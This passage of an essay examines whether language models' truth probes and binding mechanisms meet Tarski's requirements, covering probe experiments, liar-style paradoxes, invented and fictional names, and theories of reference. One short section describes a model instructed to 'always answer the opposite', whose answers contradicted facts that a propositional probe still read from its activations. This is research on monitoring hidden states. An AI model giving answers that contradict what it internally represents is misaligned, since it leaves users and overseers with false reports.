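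The first pair is therefore a clue to the second. After "the capital of France, Rome", the network should be less confident that the next subject will come with its correct attribute. If there are many possible attributes, a network that can tell the two kinds of example apart saves this many bits when it predicts the last token:

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is 1 bit when half of the examples are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are. To show that real text offers a similar incentive, Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak support, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so even an accurate article can contain events labelled false if it reports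 that they did not happen.

In the simplest version of the network, every token has its own coordinates, so we can read the trained weights directly. A subject adds its correct attribute to the running total and subtracts itself. An attribute adds the subject it belongs to and subtracts itself. If every contribution has size 1, the totals are:

| | capital of France | capital of Italy | Paris | Rome |
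|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the capital of France" contributes | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Paris" contributes | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| "Rome" contributes | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total for France and Paris (true) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for France and Rome (false) | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

When the stated attribute matches the recalled one, the terms cancel and the total is zero. A linear probe can't yet use this to separate true pairs from false ones, because the total for Italy and Paris is the exact opposite of the total for France and Rome. Any weighted sum that puts one of these false pairs below the true pairs puts the other above them.

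Layer normalisation then divides each vector by its length. The activation over the attribute also has a coordinate of size 1 for the token itself and another for its position, and attention halves the totals in the table. A true pair therefore gives a vector of length √2, and a false pair gives one of length √(2 + 4 × ¼) = √3. After normalisation, the position coordinate is 1/√2, or 0.71, for every true pair and 1/√3, or 0.58, for every false one. A probe that reads only this coordinate and uses a threshold of 0.65 classifies every pair correctly. The network also benefits, because dividing by a smaller length makes its next prediction more confident after a true pair.

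Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the weights of a one-layer network on 512 subjects, with 99% true examples. It memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 training batches, but true and false examples became linearly separable only after about 7,500. As in the simple version, the separation appeared only after normalisation.

This process resembles Tarski's clauses more than a list of verdicts. The 512 subjects and 512 attributes form 262,144 possible pairs, and the network covers them all with 512 stored facts and one comparison. A subject makes the same contribution whichever attribute follows it, as a name must under the parts requirement. The stored facts act like the list of number pairs for "is in" in the program with five places, and a statement counts as true if its pair is on the list.

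But no part of the network corresponds to a predicate. "The capital of France" is a single token, and the network learns only one relation. The comparison also assumes that each subject has exactly one correct attribute. "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Europe" are both true, but a model that recalled "France" would find a mismatch with "Europe". Ravfogel and colleagues note that with several relations, the network would need to store a separate entry for each relation for the same subject. So the comparison works as a satisfaction clause only for one predicate that gives each subject a single attribute, and only for facts that the network has stored.

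It is uncertain whether large models work this way. Small transformers trained on English sentences, one relation at a time, went through the same two phases. In Llama-3-8B, the correct ending of a sentence was about four and a half times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones, and shifting activations along the truth direction raised the probability again. This supports the idea that models use the truth of earlier text to predict what follows, but it doesn't test the comparison itself. Ravfogel and colleagues also examined saved checkpoints from Pythia-6.9B's training. Between steps 3,000 and 80,000, the share of facts for which the model gave the right ending rose from 24% to 82%, while the score of a probe for whether the preceding sentences were true rose from .59 to .80. The two phases overlapped, truth became readable gradually over many layers, and there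 was no sign that normalisation created the separation.

### Attaching attributes to names

A text can also state facts that no model has stored, for example that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, a model must record that Thailand goes with Bob, not Alice, which is called binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied binding mainly in a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights.

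They ran the model on two such texts with different people and countries, then copied activations from one run into the other. Suppose the second text has Peru where the first has France. When they replaced the activations over "France" with those over "Peru", the model answered as if Alice lived in the capital of Peru, and its answer about Bob stayed the same. When they replaced the activations over both the first name and the first country, the model answered correctly about the new person, but its answers about Alice were no better than guesses. The activation over a country therefore carries the country and a marker of which person it goes with, but not the person's name. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability.

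They also found that the marker behaves like a vector added to the content:

activation over "France" = vector for France + binding vector for the first pair

To test this, they estimated the difference between the first and second binding vectors from many texts, then added it to the activations for one country and subtracted it from those for the other. This should make the model swap Alice's and Bob's countries.

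| Binding vectors exchanged | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 100% |
| countries only | 0% | 3% |
| people only | 0% | 1% |
| countries and people | 97% | 99% |

The two exchanges cancelled out when made together, as they should if the model matches people to countries by their binding vectors. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

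This is better evidence for the parts requirement than the Chicago experiment, because "Peru" keeps its content when researchers attach it to someone new. The model also has to answer with a city, so it must combine the country it retrieves for Alice with a stored fact about capitals. The earlier test with "Velm", an invented name for Lyon, similarly requires the model to combine new and stored information. Unlike that test, Feng and Steinhardt's measured answers to questions rather than verdicts on statements.

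A binding vector seems to encode that two words go together, but not which predicate connects them, such as whether a person lives in a country or dislikes it. Vectors estimated from texts about fruit or coloured shapes also worked for texts about capitals, with 80% and 71% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

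### Reading out whole propositions

Researchers can use binding to decode what a text states. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) had already described probes for propositions about the contents of beakers and the objects in a text game. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), Feng, Russell and Steinhardt built propositions from separately decoded words. They used Tulu-2-13B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, and texts that gave two people's countries, occupations and favourite foods.

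Their method works in three steps:

1. Four linear probes scan the activations for names, countries, occupations and foods. At each position, a probe gives one item from its list or nothing.
2. For each country, occupation or food, a similarity measure finds the name whose activation has the best-matching binding vector. It uses only 50 of the 5,120 dimensions of the activations.
3. The name and the item form a proposition, such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

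Feng and colleagues fitted the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and their Spanish translations. For comparison, they questioned the model directly. The overlap score is the number of propositions in both the correct set and the decoded set, divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Text | All six propositions right: probe | All six right: questioning | Overlap: probe | Overlap: questioning |
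|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% | .99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 93% | .90 | .98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 40% | .78 | .78 |

Most of the errors on stories probably came from failing to find the words rather than from matching them to the wrong people. The four word probes found the complete set of names, foods, countries and occupations in 99%, 85%, 92% and 88% of the stories. If their errors were independent, all four would succeed in about 68% of the stories, not far above 55%. When 50 random dimensions replaced the binding dimensions, the overlap on templates fell to .33. Someone who knew all the words but guessed who they belonged to would score about the same, because three of the six propositions would be right and the two sets would contain nine different propositions between them.

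The decoded propositions could differ from the model's answers. After the instruction "Always answer the opposite", questioning recovered the full set from only 7% of the templates, but the probe still recovered it from 98%. The model evidently still represented who lived where, even though its answers contradicted this.

The researchers supply the predicates in the output and assign each one to a kind of word, so the method writes "LivesIn" whenever it matches a name with a country. If a story said that Greg had fled from Italy, the output could still be LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The method also cannot express "not". The similarity measure had trouble with larger groups and did not clearly separate the second and third people in texts about three.

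### Finding the right word again

With only two people, a model can find Bob's country by remembering that Bob came second. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether this is enough for longer lists. One text might state that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and then ask what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. Gur-Arieh and colleagues moved the activation at the end of the second question into the first run, just before the model retrieved its answer. The new answer shows what that activation contained:

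| What the model uses | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| position: the second person | jam |
| the name: Ann | ale |
| a pointer to the answer word | pie |

All nine models tested, with 2 to 72 billion weights, used a mixture of the three mechanisms. Position dominated at the beginning and end of a list of twenty, but in Gemma-2-2B it explained only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the rest came from nearby places in the list, as if the model encoded position only roughly. A formula combining all three mechanisms matched Gemma-2-2B's predictions with a similarity of about .95 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with .44 for position alone.

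Looking up an item by name fits the parts requirement best, because Ann's drink then depends on the word "Ann" and not on its place in the list. In Tarski's clauses, "Ann" refers to the same person wherever it occurs, and her drink is never confused with that of a neighbour in the list. The models' method is less exact, and it gets worse as the list gets longer.

None of this distinguishes one relation from another. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) found that a few dimensions recording order determine binding, but did not examine the role of the predicate. Their later paper, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), studied texts that state several facts about each person. In one example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin.

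In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, Dai and colleagues found that the attribute words form a grid. One direction follows the order in which the text introduced the people or things, and the other follows the order of the relations. "Berlin" would be in the cell for the second person and the second relation. Dai and colleagues then asked the model "Sean is to Perm as Jose is to what?", which shows the relation by example. When they moved the activation over "Berlin" around the plane, the model favoured "Berlin" most when the activation was in the word's original cell. When they shifted the example word to the next relation, the model moved towards the answer in that column.

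The grid separates different facts about the same person, which a single binding vector cannot do. But its columns follow the order in which relations appear in a text. The second column might stand for "lives in" in one text and "likes to eat" in another, so the column number isn't the semantic value of "lives in". To meet the parts requirement, the model also needs a state for the predicate itself that makes the same contribution in every sentence.

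### Information that a model holds but does not use

A probe may find the parts of a sentence in an activation that plays no role in the verdict. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found a clear example of unused information in Qwen3-32B. In a list such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the activations over Bob's sentence contain both Bob's trait and a copy of Alice's. The two traits lie in nearly unrelated directions, which Bogdan and Lindsey call the current-entity and prior-entity slots.

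They gave the model a text in which Alice was funny and asked whether the list included anyone tall. They then replaced some of the activations with ones from a text in which Alice was tall. Replacing the activations over Alice's sentence made the model more likely to answer yes. Replacing those over Bob's sentence, which also contain Alice's trait, changed almost nothing. The result was the same when they asked for the name of the tall character. However, the model does use the copy of Alice's trait over Bob's sentence to work out who came after Alice.

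Truth probes usually read the activation at the end of a statement. Even if another probe could read "Lyon", "is in" and "France" from the same activation, the model might have computed its verdict from earlier copies of that information, and only an intervention can show which copies it used.

The model's representation must also preserve the order of the names, since "Lyon is in France" is true and "France is in Lyon" is not. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, used sentences in which, for example, a doctor treats a nurse or a nurse treats a doctor. In three models, linear probes on the full activation identified who did what to whom with almost perfect accuracy. The researchers then looked for a direction that the models use to assign these roles. In two models, shifting activations along the best candidate directions changed which person the model named, but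 affected the underlying assignment no more than control directions did. As with truth directions, changing the answer was not enough to show that they had found the state the model computes with.

Bogdan and Lindsey also found that many models could not correctly process sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" followed by one in which Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks. Qwen3-32B barely beat guessing when asked who prepared or consumed what, and much larger open models often failed. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. The combined and separate sentences have the same truth conditions under Tarski's clauses, so a model that applied those clauses would do equally well on both. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently, so not all transformers have this weakness, but nobody has published an account of how those two models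 do it.

### Variables, "some" and "all"

Tarski's variables refer to entries in a sequence, with x₁ referring to the first entry and x₂ to the second. The rows of Dai and colleagues' grid are the nearest thing to this in the binding experiments, because a row stands for the first or second thing in the text, whatever that is. Dai and colleagues compare their grid with Discourse Representation Theory, a formal theory in linguistics that gives each thing in a text a variable and lists conditions on it, such as table(x) and manufactured_in(x, Australia).

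Tarski's clause for "some", however, requires the entry to vary, while a row of the grid records only what the text states about one thing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) on how transformers learn variable binding in symbolic programs. But a variable in a program usually has one value at a time, so tracking that value is closer to reference than to quantification.

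The most relevant evidence on "some" is Bogdan and Lindsey's question about whether anyone in the list is tall. Making one character tall was enough to move the answer towards yes, which is how "some" should work. But the model could also answer by checking whether the word "tall" appears anywhere, without keeping track of who is tall. A question with two conditions would rule this out:

| List | Is anyone both tall and brave? |
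|---|---|
| Alice is tall and brave. Bob is cool and funny. | yes |
| Alice is tall and funny. Bob is cool and brave. | no |

The two lists contain the same words, so to answer correctly, a model must check whether one person meets both conditions. Researchers could then swap the binding vectors of "brave" and "funny" in the first list. If the answer changed to no, the model would be applying Tarski's clause to a short list rather than to all objects. None of the studies described here includes this test.

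Bogdan and Lindsey tested a question about two characters at once, whether any neighbours in the list have opposite traits. They shifted the activation over Bob's trait, "cool", so that its copy of Alice's trait pointed towards "uncool", and the model became more likely to report a conflict. The model can therefore check a relation between two things, at least when they are neighbours and it has stored both traits in one place. In Tarski's definition, any two entries of a sequence can satisfy a relation, wherever they are in the sequence.

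None of these experiments tests "all" directly. The closest is Poulis and colleagues' sentence about two cities, since "exactly two" of two cities means all of them. Their probes classified such sentences well, but this doesn't show how the model reached its verdict. An intervention could test this by changing the country of one city in a longer list. That should make "All of these cities are in France" false, even if all the others are in France.

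Sentences without a list are harder still. A model can establish that some city is outside France by recalling Tokyo. But no single example can establish that every city is on land, and checking every city the model can name would miss the ones it can't. People rely on general knowledge for such sentences, and a model might do the same. The binding experiments don't show how a model judges these sentences, since they test how it binds words in a short text.

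### Content without a verdict, and a verdict without content

The binding experiments are good evidence that models keep names and attributes as separate states that they can recombine. They don't show that a truth verdict comes from those states, because they measured answers to questions or decoded what a text states. The propositional probe and the truth probe extract different things. If both worked perfectly on statements about places, they would give:

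| Statement | Propositional probe | Truth probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon is in France. | In(Lyon, France) | true |
| Tokyo is in Japan. | In(Tokyo, Japan) | true |
| Lyon is in Japan. | In(Lyon, Japan) | false |

The propositional probe distinguishes the first two statements but treats the false one just like the true ones. The truth probe doesn't distinguish the first two, but it does separate the false one from the true ones. Feng and colleagues' texts are about invented people, so a decoded proposition is correct if it matches the text, regardless of what is true in the world. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the general project of finding the internal representations a system uses "representational interpretability".

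Tarski's definition connects the two columns. Given what "Lyon", "Japan" and "is in" stand for, the structure In(Lyon, Japan) determines a truth condition, and the facts then determine the truth value. Researchers could test whether a model makes the same connection by changing the structure and measuring the truth score. For example, in the statement "Lyon and Tokyo are in France and Japan, respectively", exchanging the binding vectors of "France" and "Japan" should turn the content into the false claim that Lyon is in Japan and Tokyo is in France, without changing any words. If the truth score fell, it would depend on which city the model had bound to which country. If the score stayed high while the propositional probe detected the exchange, it would have to depend on something else, such as the close association between the words.

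## Paradoxical sentences, fiction and names that refer to nothing

Tarski's definition assumes that every name refers to something and that no sentence is about its own truth. English has sentences that break each assumption, and a linear probe returns a score for them anyway.

### The undefinability theorem

Tarski's undefinability theorem applies to any language that can express arithmetic. Arithmetic has words for numbers but not for sentences, so the proof first gives every formula a number, much as a computer stores text as digits. A formula about numbers can then also be about formulas. The theorem, as in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026), is that no formula True(x) of arithmetic meets this condition for every sentence φ:

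True(the number of φ) holds if and only if φ holds.

The proof builds a sentence that amounts to a denial of its own truth.

1. Suppose that such a formula True(x) exists.
2. Take any formula with one free variable, such as "x is even", and put the formula's own number in place of x. If "x is even" has the number 46, the result is "46 is even". Call this sentence the formula's self-application. A routine calculation leads from a formula's number to the number of its self-application, so arithmetic can express the connection.
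3. Arithmetic therefore contains the formula "the self-application of formula x is not True". Call its number d.
4. Let L be the self-application of formula d. Putting d in place of x shows that L holds if and only if the self-application of formula d is not True. But the self-application of formula d is L. So L holds if and only if L is not True.
5. By the supposition, L is True if and only if L holds. This contradicts step 4, so no such formula exists.

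The method is called diagonalization because, if we list the formulas down the side of a table and their numbers along the top, the cases where a formula is applied to its own number lie on the diagonal.

Kurt Gödel also discovered Tarski's undefinability theorem, in 1930, according to Wikipedia's article *Tarski's undefinability theorem*. The theorem shows that arithmetic can't define its own truth, but set theory, a stronger language, contains a formula that holds of exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. As *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) points out, the theorem therefore doesn't conflict with Tarski's own definition, which belongs to a metalanguage.

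### A sentence about the probe

Jansma, in *Truth is not a direction*, applies this reasoning to truth probes with the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the sentence is true, a correct probe should return TRUE, but then the score isn't FALSE, so the sentence is false. If the sentence is false, a correct probe should return FALSE, which makes the sentence true. Jansma concludes from this paradox that no probe, linear or not, can exactly capture truth for a language rich enough to describe the probe and its outputs.

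Jansma also tried such sentences on a real probe of the model Qwen3.5-4B. After training on 120 labelled sentences, the probe classified 94% of 36 held-out sentences correctly, and its only mistakes were on arithmetic, such as five times seven. Its scores for sentences about its own score followed no clear pattern. It did classify "This sentence is written in English" correctly, so self-reference alone did not make it fail.

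The paradox appears only if we assume that the probe is always right. A real probe is a fixed function, so it gives the sentence some score, and the score settles whether the sentence is true:

| Score | Probe's verdict | Is the sentence true? | Is the probe right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | true | no, because the verdict isn't "false" | no |
| 0.3 | false | yes, because the verdict is "false" | no |

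Anyone can find out the sentence's truth value by running the probe, so the argument proves that the probe makes at least one mistake, not that the sentence is paradoxical. The probe therefore could not have passed Jansma's test, since any score would have been wrong.

A second probe could classify the same sentence correctly, because the sentence is about the first probe. People have the same problem. If Anna believes the sentence "Anna does not believe this sentence", she believes something false, and if she doesn't, she fails to believe something true. So despite the title of Jansma's post, the argument doesn't depend on whether truth is a direction, or on anything else about language models.

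It also doesn't affect a probe that is only claimed to work on simple factual statements. Marks and Tegmark's sentences about cities, Spanish words and numbers can't refer to a probe or its scores, so Jansma's sentence isn't among them. Tarski accepted a similar restriction. He defined truth for a language from outside that language and, as *On Tarski's Undefinability Theorem* (2010) notes, doubted that anyone could define it properly for English. No probe can meet the match requirement for all of English, but Tarski didn't claim that his definition could either.

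Removing words like "probe" and "score" from a language isn't always enough to avoid the problem. Running a language model is a long calculation, so arithmetic can describe it, and diagonalization then produces a sentence of arithmetic that is true if and only if the probe classes it as false. But that sentence would have to include the model's weights, about four billion for Qwen3.5-4B, which would make it far too long for the model to process. A model with a limited input length can process only finitely many sentences, and a list is enough to define truth for those, as in Tarski's language of 1,000 sentences. The undefinability theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe will misclassify any sentence of arithmetic short enough for the model to process. Jansma's sentence is short because English can refer to the probe without describing how it works.

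### Scores between true and false

One reply to Jansma's argument is that truth might come in degrees, as a probe's scores do. If a sentence has degree of truth x, its negation has degree 1 − x. The liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", amounts to its own negation, so its degree of truth must satisfy x = 1 − x, which gives x = 1/2. This value is a fixed point of the function 1 − x, meaning that the function leaves it unchanged. Jansma notes that every continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. So if a sentence's degree of truth varies continuously with its own score, there is always a score that equals the resulting degree of truth.

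The reply fails for Jansma's next example, "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". This sentence is completely true if its score is below 0.5 and completely false otherwise:

f(x) = 1 if x < 0.5, and f(x) = 0 if x ≥ 0.5

A correct score x would have to satisfy x = f(x). But f(0) is 1, f(1) is 0, and for any x between 0 and 1, f(x) is either 0 or 1, so f(x) never equals x. The function has no fixed point because it jumps at 0.5. We could exclude sentences that compare a score with a threshold, but researchers make this same comparison when they turn a score into a verdict.

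Jansma adds that a probe doesn't follow the rules of a graded logic just because its scores lie between 0 and 1. Germans Savcisens and Tina Eliassi-Rad say in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that a score of 0.5 might mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't distinguish the activations.

Even with a third verdict, "neither", the probe can't classify Jansma's original sentence correctly. If the verdict is "neither", it isn't "false", so the sentence is false and "neither" is wrong as well. A probe that uses "neither" only to withhold judgment avoids a wrong verdict, but it still fails to classify a sentence that has a truth value.

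### Sentences that wait for each other

Unlike Jansma's sentence, some sentences about truth have no settled truth value. "This sentence is false" can't consistently be true or false, while "This sentence is true" can consistently be either. The philosopher Saul Kripke described a process that starts with every sentence undecided and assigns truth values step by step, using only values already assigned. He called a sentence grounded if this process eventually gives it a value. These two sentences never get one, because each depends only on itself.

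In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) tested truth directions on ungrounded sentences that still have a unique solution. For example, let A be "B is true", B be "C is false", and C be "A is false and B is true". Each sentence's truth value depends on another's, so the process of assigning values can't start. But only one of the eight possible combinations of truth values is consistent, the one in which A and B are true and C is false.

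Bae wrote 56 puzzles of this kind and made two variants of each. In the grounded variant, Bae replaced enough of the references with constants to break the circle without changing the solution. The constraint variant expresses the same logical conditions as rules about bits, without mentioning truth. For each of four models with 8 to 70 billion weights, Bae used arithmetic statements to find a truth direction, then read the activation at the end of each puzzle, before the model began to write its reasoning.

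| Puzzle | AUROC of the truth direction | Correct written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | .69 to .85 | 72% |
| Circular | .44 to .51 | 32% |
| Constraints | .52 to .60 | 18% |

The probes scored at chance on the circular puzzles, as we would expect if the models worked out truth values step by step. But the probes did almost as badly on the constraint puzzles, which don't mention truth, so the difficulty of the puzzles could explain both results. Bae also notes that the models may represent the answers in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

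The written answers do show a specific effect of circularity. The models wrongly called the circular puzzles inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than the grounded ones and 36 points more often than the constraint ones. The models seem to treat truth values that depend on each other as a sign of contradiction, as they are in the liar sentence, even though these puzzles are consistent.

### Statements about places that don't exist

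Tarski's clauses also don't apply when a name refers to nothing. Under the clause for "is in", "Staakess is in Marbate" is true if the thing the first name refers to is in the thing the second refers to, but there is no such city or country. Bertrand Russell would have counted such a sentence as false, while P. F. Strawson would have said that it is neither true nor false.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained probes to put sentences like this in a separate class. They invented names by breaking real ones into short sequences of letters and having a program recombine the sequences at random, weighted by how often one follows another in the real names. They discarded any name found in a geographical database or a web search, which left 219 cities and 138 countries. They invented medicines, diseases and nouns in a similar way. Their three datasets contain more than 22,000 true, false and "neither"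 statements, about half of them negated.

They class a statement as "neither" if the model's stored information supports neither the statement nor its negation strongly enough, so a statement about a real but obscure city can be "neither" for one model and true or false for another. But whether a statement lacks a truth value in Tarski's sense doesn't depend on what any person or model has learned.

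Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train three linear probes, one each to separate true, false and "neither" statements from the rest. Their method uses the activations over every word instead of only the last, and combines the three scores into probabilities. Across 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion weights each, it classified statements better than older probes trained only on true and false ones, and it transferred better to new topics. The older probes often confidently classified statements about invented places as true or false. The comparison favours the new method, because the older probes had no examples of the third class during training. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tried to compensate by counting a statement as "neither" whenever an older probe didn't give it a single label.

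They conclude that models represent true, false and "neither" as distinct signals, and that truth and falsehood aren't simple opposites. Part of their evidence is that the direction for "true" and the direction for "false" don't point in exactly opposite ways. But training with a third class can produce this result by itself. In an invented example, true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0), and statements with invented names at (0, 3). Truth and falsehood are exact opposites here. But the mean of the other two classes is (−0.5, 1.5) for "true" and (0.5, 1.5) for "false", so the differences of means are:

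- "true" against the rest: (1.5, −1.5)
- "false" against the rest: (−1.5, −1.5)

These directions are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0 instead of −1. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use maximum-margin classifiers, which would give −0.8 on the same three points.

To see whether the directions affect a model's output, they shifted activations just before the end of statements such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia". They then compared the change in the probability of the correct ending with the change for a random ending of the same length. The effect was 0.44 standard deviations for their "true" direction, 0.41 for Bürger and colleagues' probe and 0.16 for the difference of means. They tested only truth directions, so the experiment doesn't show that the models use the "neither" direction.

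### Invented names and fictional ones

A sentence about an invented city refers to nothing and is also unfamiliar to a model. Fiction separates these properties, since models are trained on a great deal of text about places that don't exist. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, used the same 16 models and added fictional statements to the same datasets. One such statement puts Bikini Bottom, the setting of the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, in the Pacific Ocean.

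Dies and colleagues first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled all the statements with invented names as true, trained the probe again, and counted how many real truths it no longer accepted. They did the same with the fictional statements and, as a control, with random vectors that had a similar spread to real activations. These are the losses as shares of all the true test statements, pooled over the models:

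| Topic | Invented names relabelled | Fiction relabelled | Random vectors relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Medicines | 4.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Word definitions | 32.7% | 4.1% | 2.6% |

The losses were largest for word definitions, where the new probe rejected 47% of the truths that the original had accepted. The difference between invented names and fiction probably reflects where the activations lie. Dies and colleagues found that activations for statements with invented names lie close to those for ordinary true and false statements, while those for fictional statements form a separate group. If a probe has to count the nearby statements as true, its dividing line is more likely to put some real truths on the wrong side.

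The comparison is uneven because every topic had more statements with invented names than fictional ones: 1,752 against 700 for cities, 1,000 against 804 for medicines and 3,500 against 2,448 for word definitions. But the medicine sets are similar in size, and invented names still caused seven times as many losses there.

Dies and colleagues also put 100 statements, either fictional or containing invented names, before questions about true statements. The models stopped accepting 21% to 36% of the true statements after invented names, and 18% to 26% after fiction. The study did not include a test with 100 ordinary statements, so some of the effect may come from putting any long list before a question.

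### A missing truth value or unfamiliar text

Dies and colleagues found that models represent statements about Staakess and Bikini Bottom differently, and they attribute the difference to familiarity. This is evidence against a single signal for all sentences without a truth value. It isn't decisive, because fictional names also have a distinctive style, and a model might treat the statement about Bikini Bottom as true in the cartoon.

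A sentence with an invented name may lack a truth value. It also contains unfamiliar words, and the model has no information about it. Any one of these features could produce a third signal. Other sentences have different combinations of them.

| Statement | Lacks a truth value? | Model lacks information? | Unfamiliar words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Staakess is in Marbate. | disputed | yes | yes |
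| PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors. | no, it is true | perhaps | yes |
| The city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. | disputed | no | no |
| The patients improved. (Three of the five did.) | arguably | no | no |

A direction separate from the truth direction need not mark sentences that lack a truth value. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) describes a small study of Gemma 3 4B that used 15 topics, each written as a truth, an ordinary falsehood, a necessary falsehood and two other kinds of statement. A probe for impossibility perfectly separated necessary falsehoods from ordinary ones on new topics, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, even though both kinds of sentence are false. The impossibility direction partly overlapped with one for semantically odd sentences, so it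 may respond in part to strange wording.

One way to rule out unfamiliar words would be to compare these two sentences:

- Lyon is in France and Staakess is in Marbate.
- Lyon is in France or Staakess is in Marbate.

Suppose a true sentence is joined to an undecided one containing unfamiliar names, once with "and" and once with "or". In the three-valued logic that Bae uses to define groundedness, the "and" sentence is undecided, but the "or" sentence is true because one true part is enough. A "neither" signal that only responds to unfamiliar names should be equally strong for both sentences, while a signal that works like a truth value should disappear for the "or" sentence. However, some other three-valued logics leave both sentences without a truth value, and a signal for missing information could also disappear for the "or" sentence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use only simple statements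 and their negations, so their data can't settle this.

The sentence about patients avoids the problem of missing information. A prompt in *Neither True nor False* (Nakshbandi, An and colleagues, 2026) might state that three of five patients improved after taking a drug and two did not. Many linguists hold that "The patients improved" is then not true, because two didn't, and that "The patients didn't improve" isn't true either, because three did. Adults often judge both sentences to be neither completely true nor completely false.

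Nakshbandi and colleagues gave seven models with 7 to 9 billion weights 100 such situations and offered them the answers "true", "false" and "neither". On average, the models chose "neither" for both sentences in 5% of the situations, and the best model did so in 15%. They called the negated sentence false 84% of the time. They got the facts right, because they were at least 96% accurate on versions with "all" and "not all". Explaining the rule had mixed effects. It raised the share of situations in which Yi-1.5-9B chose "neither" for both sentences from 1% to 56%, but it also raised the share in which Llama-3.1-8B called both false from 54% to 99%.

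These models can therefore identify a sentence as not true, but they usually go on to label it false. Their activations might still distinguish false sentences from those that are neither true nor false, since Nakshbandi and colleagues tested only the models' answers. Running a three-way probe on the same prompts would help to find out. The prompts give all the relevant facts in ordinary words, so if a probe trained on invented names also classed these sentences as "neither", unfamiliar names or missing information would be unlikely to explain the result.

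## What connects the model's words to things in the world

Tarski's clauses don't explain why "Lyon" refers to a city and "Staakess" refers to nothing. The reference requirement, that a model's semantic values be things in the world, is the hardest of the four to test, because philosophers disagree about what reference is. Some think there are no facts about reference beyond the truth conditions of whole sentences.

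### Why a list of names does not explain reference

Tarski reduced truth to reference, meaning what names refer to and what predicates apply to. For names, he gave a list that pairs "Paris" with Paris, "Lyon" with Lyon, and so on. Field argued in 1972 that this list is correct but does not explain reference.

Field compares the list with one that a nineteenth-century chemist could have made of valences, the numbers that represent how each element combines with others. Its entries would have included +1 for potassium and −2 for sulphur. Every entry would have been correct, but the list would not have explained why potassium has the valence it does. Scientists explained this early in the twentieth century by tracing valence to the structure of atoms. Field adds that if a list were enough, we could make witchcraft scientifically respectable by listing who bewitched whom.

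Chemists also apply valence to groups of atoms, and the valence of a group depends on its elements and their arrangement. Similarly, Tarski's clauses for "not", "and" and "some" define the truth of a sentence in terms of its parts and their arrangement, and Field considers these clauses Tarski's real contribution. But they start from the reference of the simplest words, and nothing in the definition explains that reference the way atomic structure explains the valence of an element. The list also doesn't show what words would have referred to if people had used them differently. If everyone had always called Lyon "Paris", then "Paris" would have referred to Lyon, but the list pairs "Paris" with Paris however people use the word.

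Researchers who decode a model's activations produce a similar list. Feng and colleagues use word probes to match some activations with Italy and others with France, usually correctly. But we can't tell from these matches what would make an activation stand for the country of Italy instead of the word "Italy", or whether it stands for anything.

Field wanted an explanation of reference because he was a physicalist, meaning he thought physical facts can in principle explain all the others. A physicalist who found that nothing physical connects "Paris" with Paris would have to give up either physicalism or the notion of reference. Field later became a deflationist and stopped asking for this explanation, but many philosophers still want one.

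### Davidson's alternative

The philosopher Donald Davidson rejected this order of explanation in *Reality Without Reference* (1977). He argued that words refer only in the context of sentences and that people need whole sentences to do anything with language, so their behaviour is more direct evidence about truth than about reference. He therefore treated reference as a theoretical construct, needed only as part of a theory of truth.

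Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, explains how the evidence works. Suppose we are interpreting an unfamiliar language and notice that its speakers accept "Asa runs" when Asa runs. We then look for a theory that implies the matching T-sentence. We reject a theory that assigns Beth to "Asa" and keeps the usual interpretation of "runs", because it implies that "Asa runs" is true when Beth runs.

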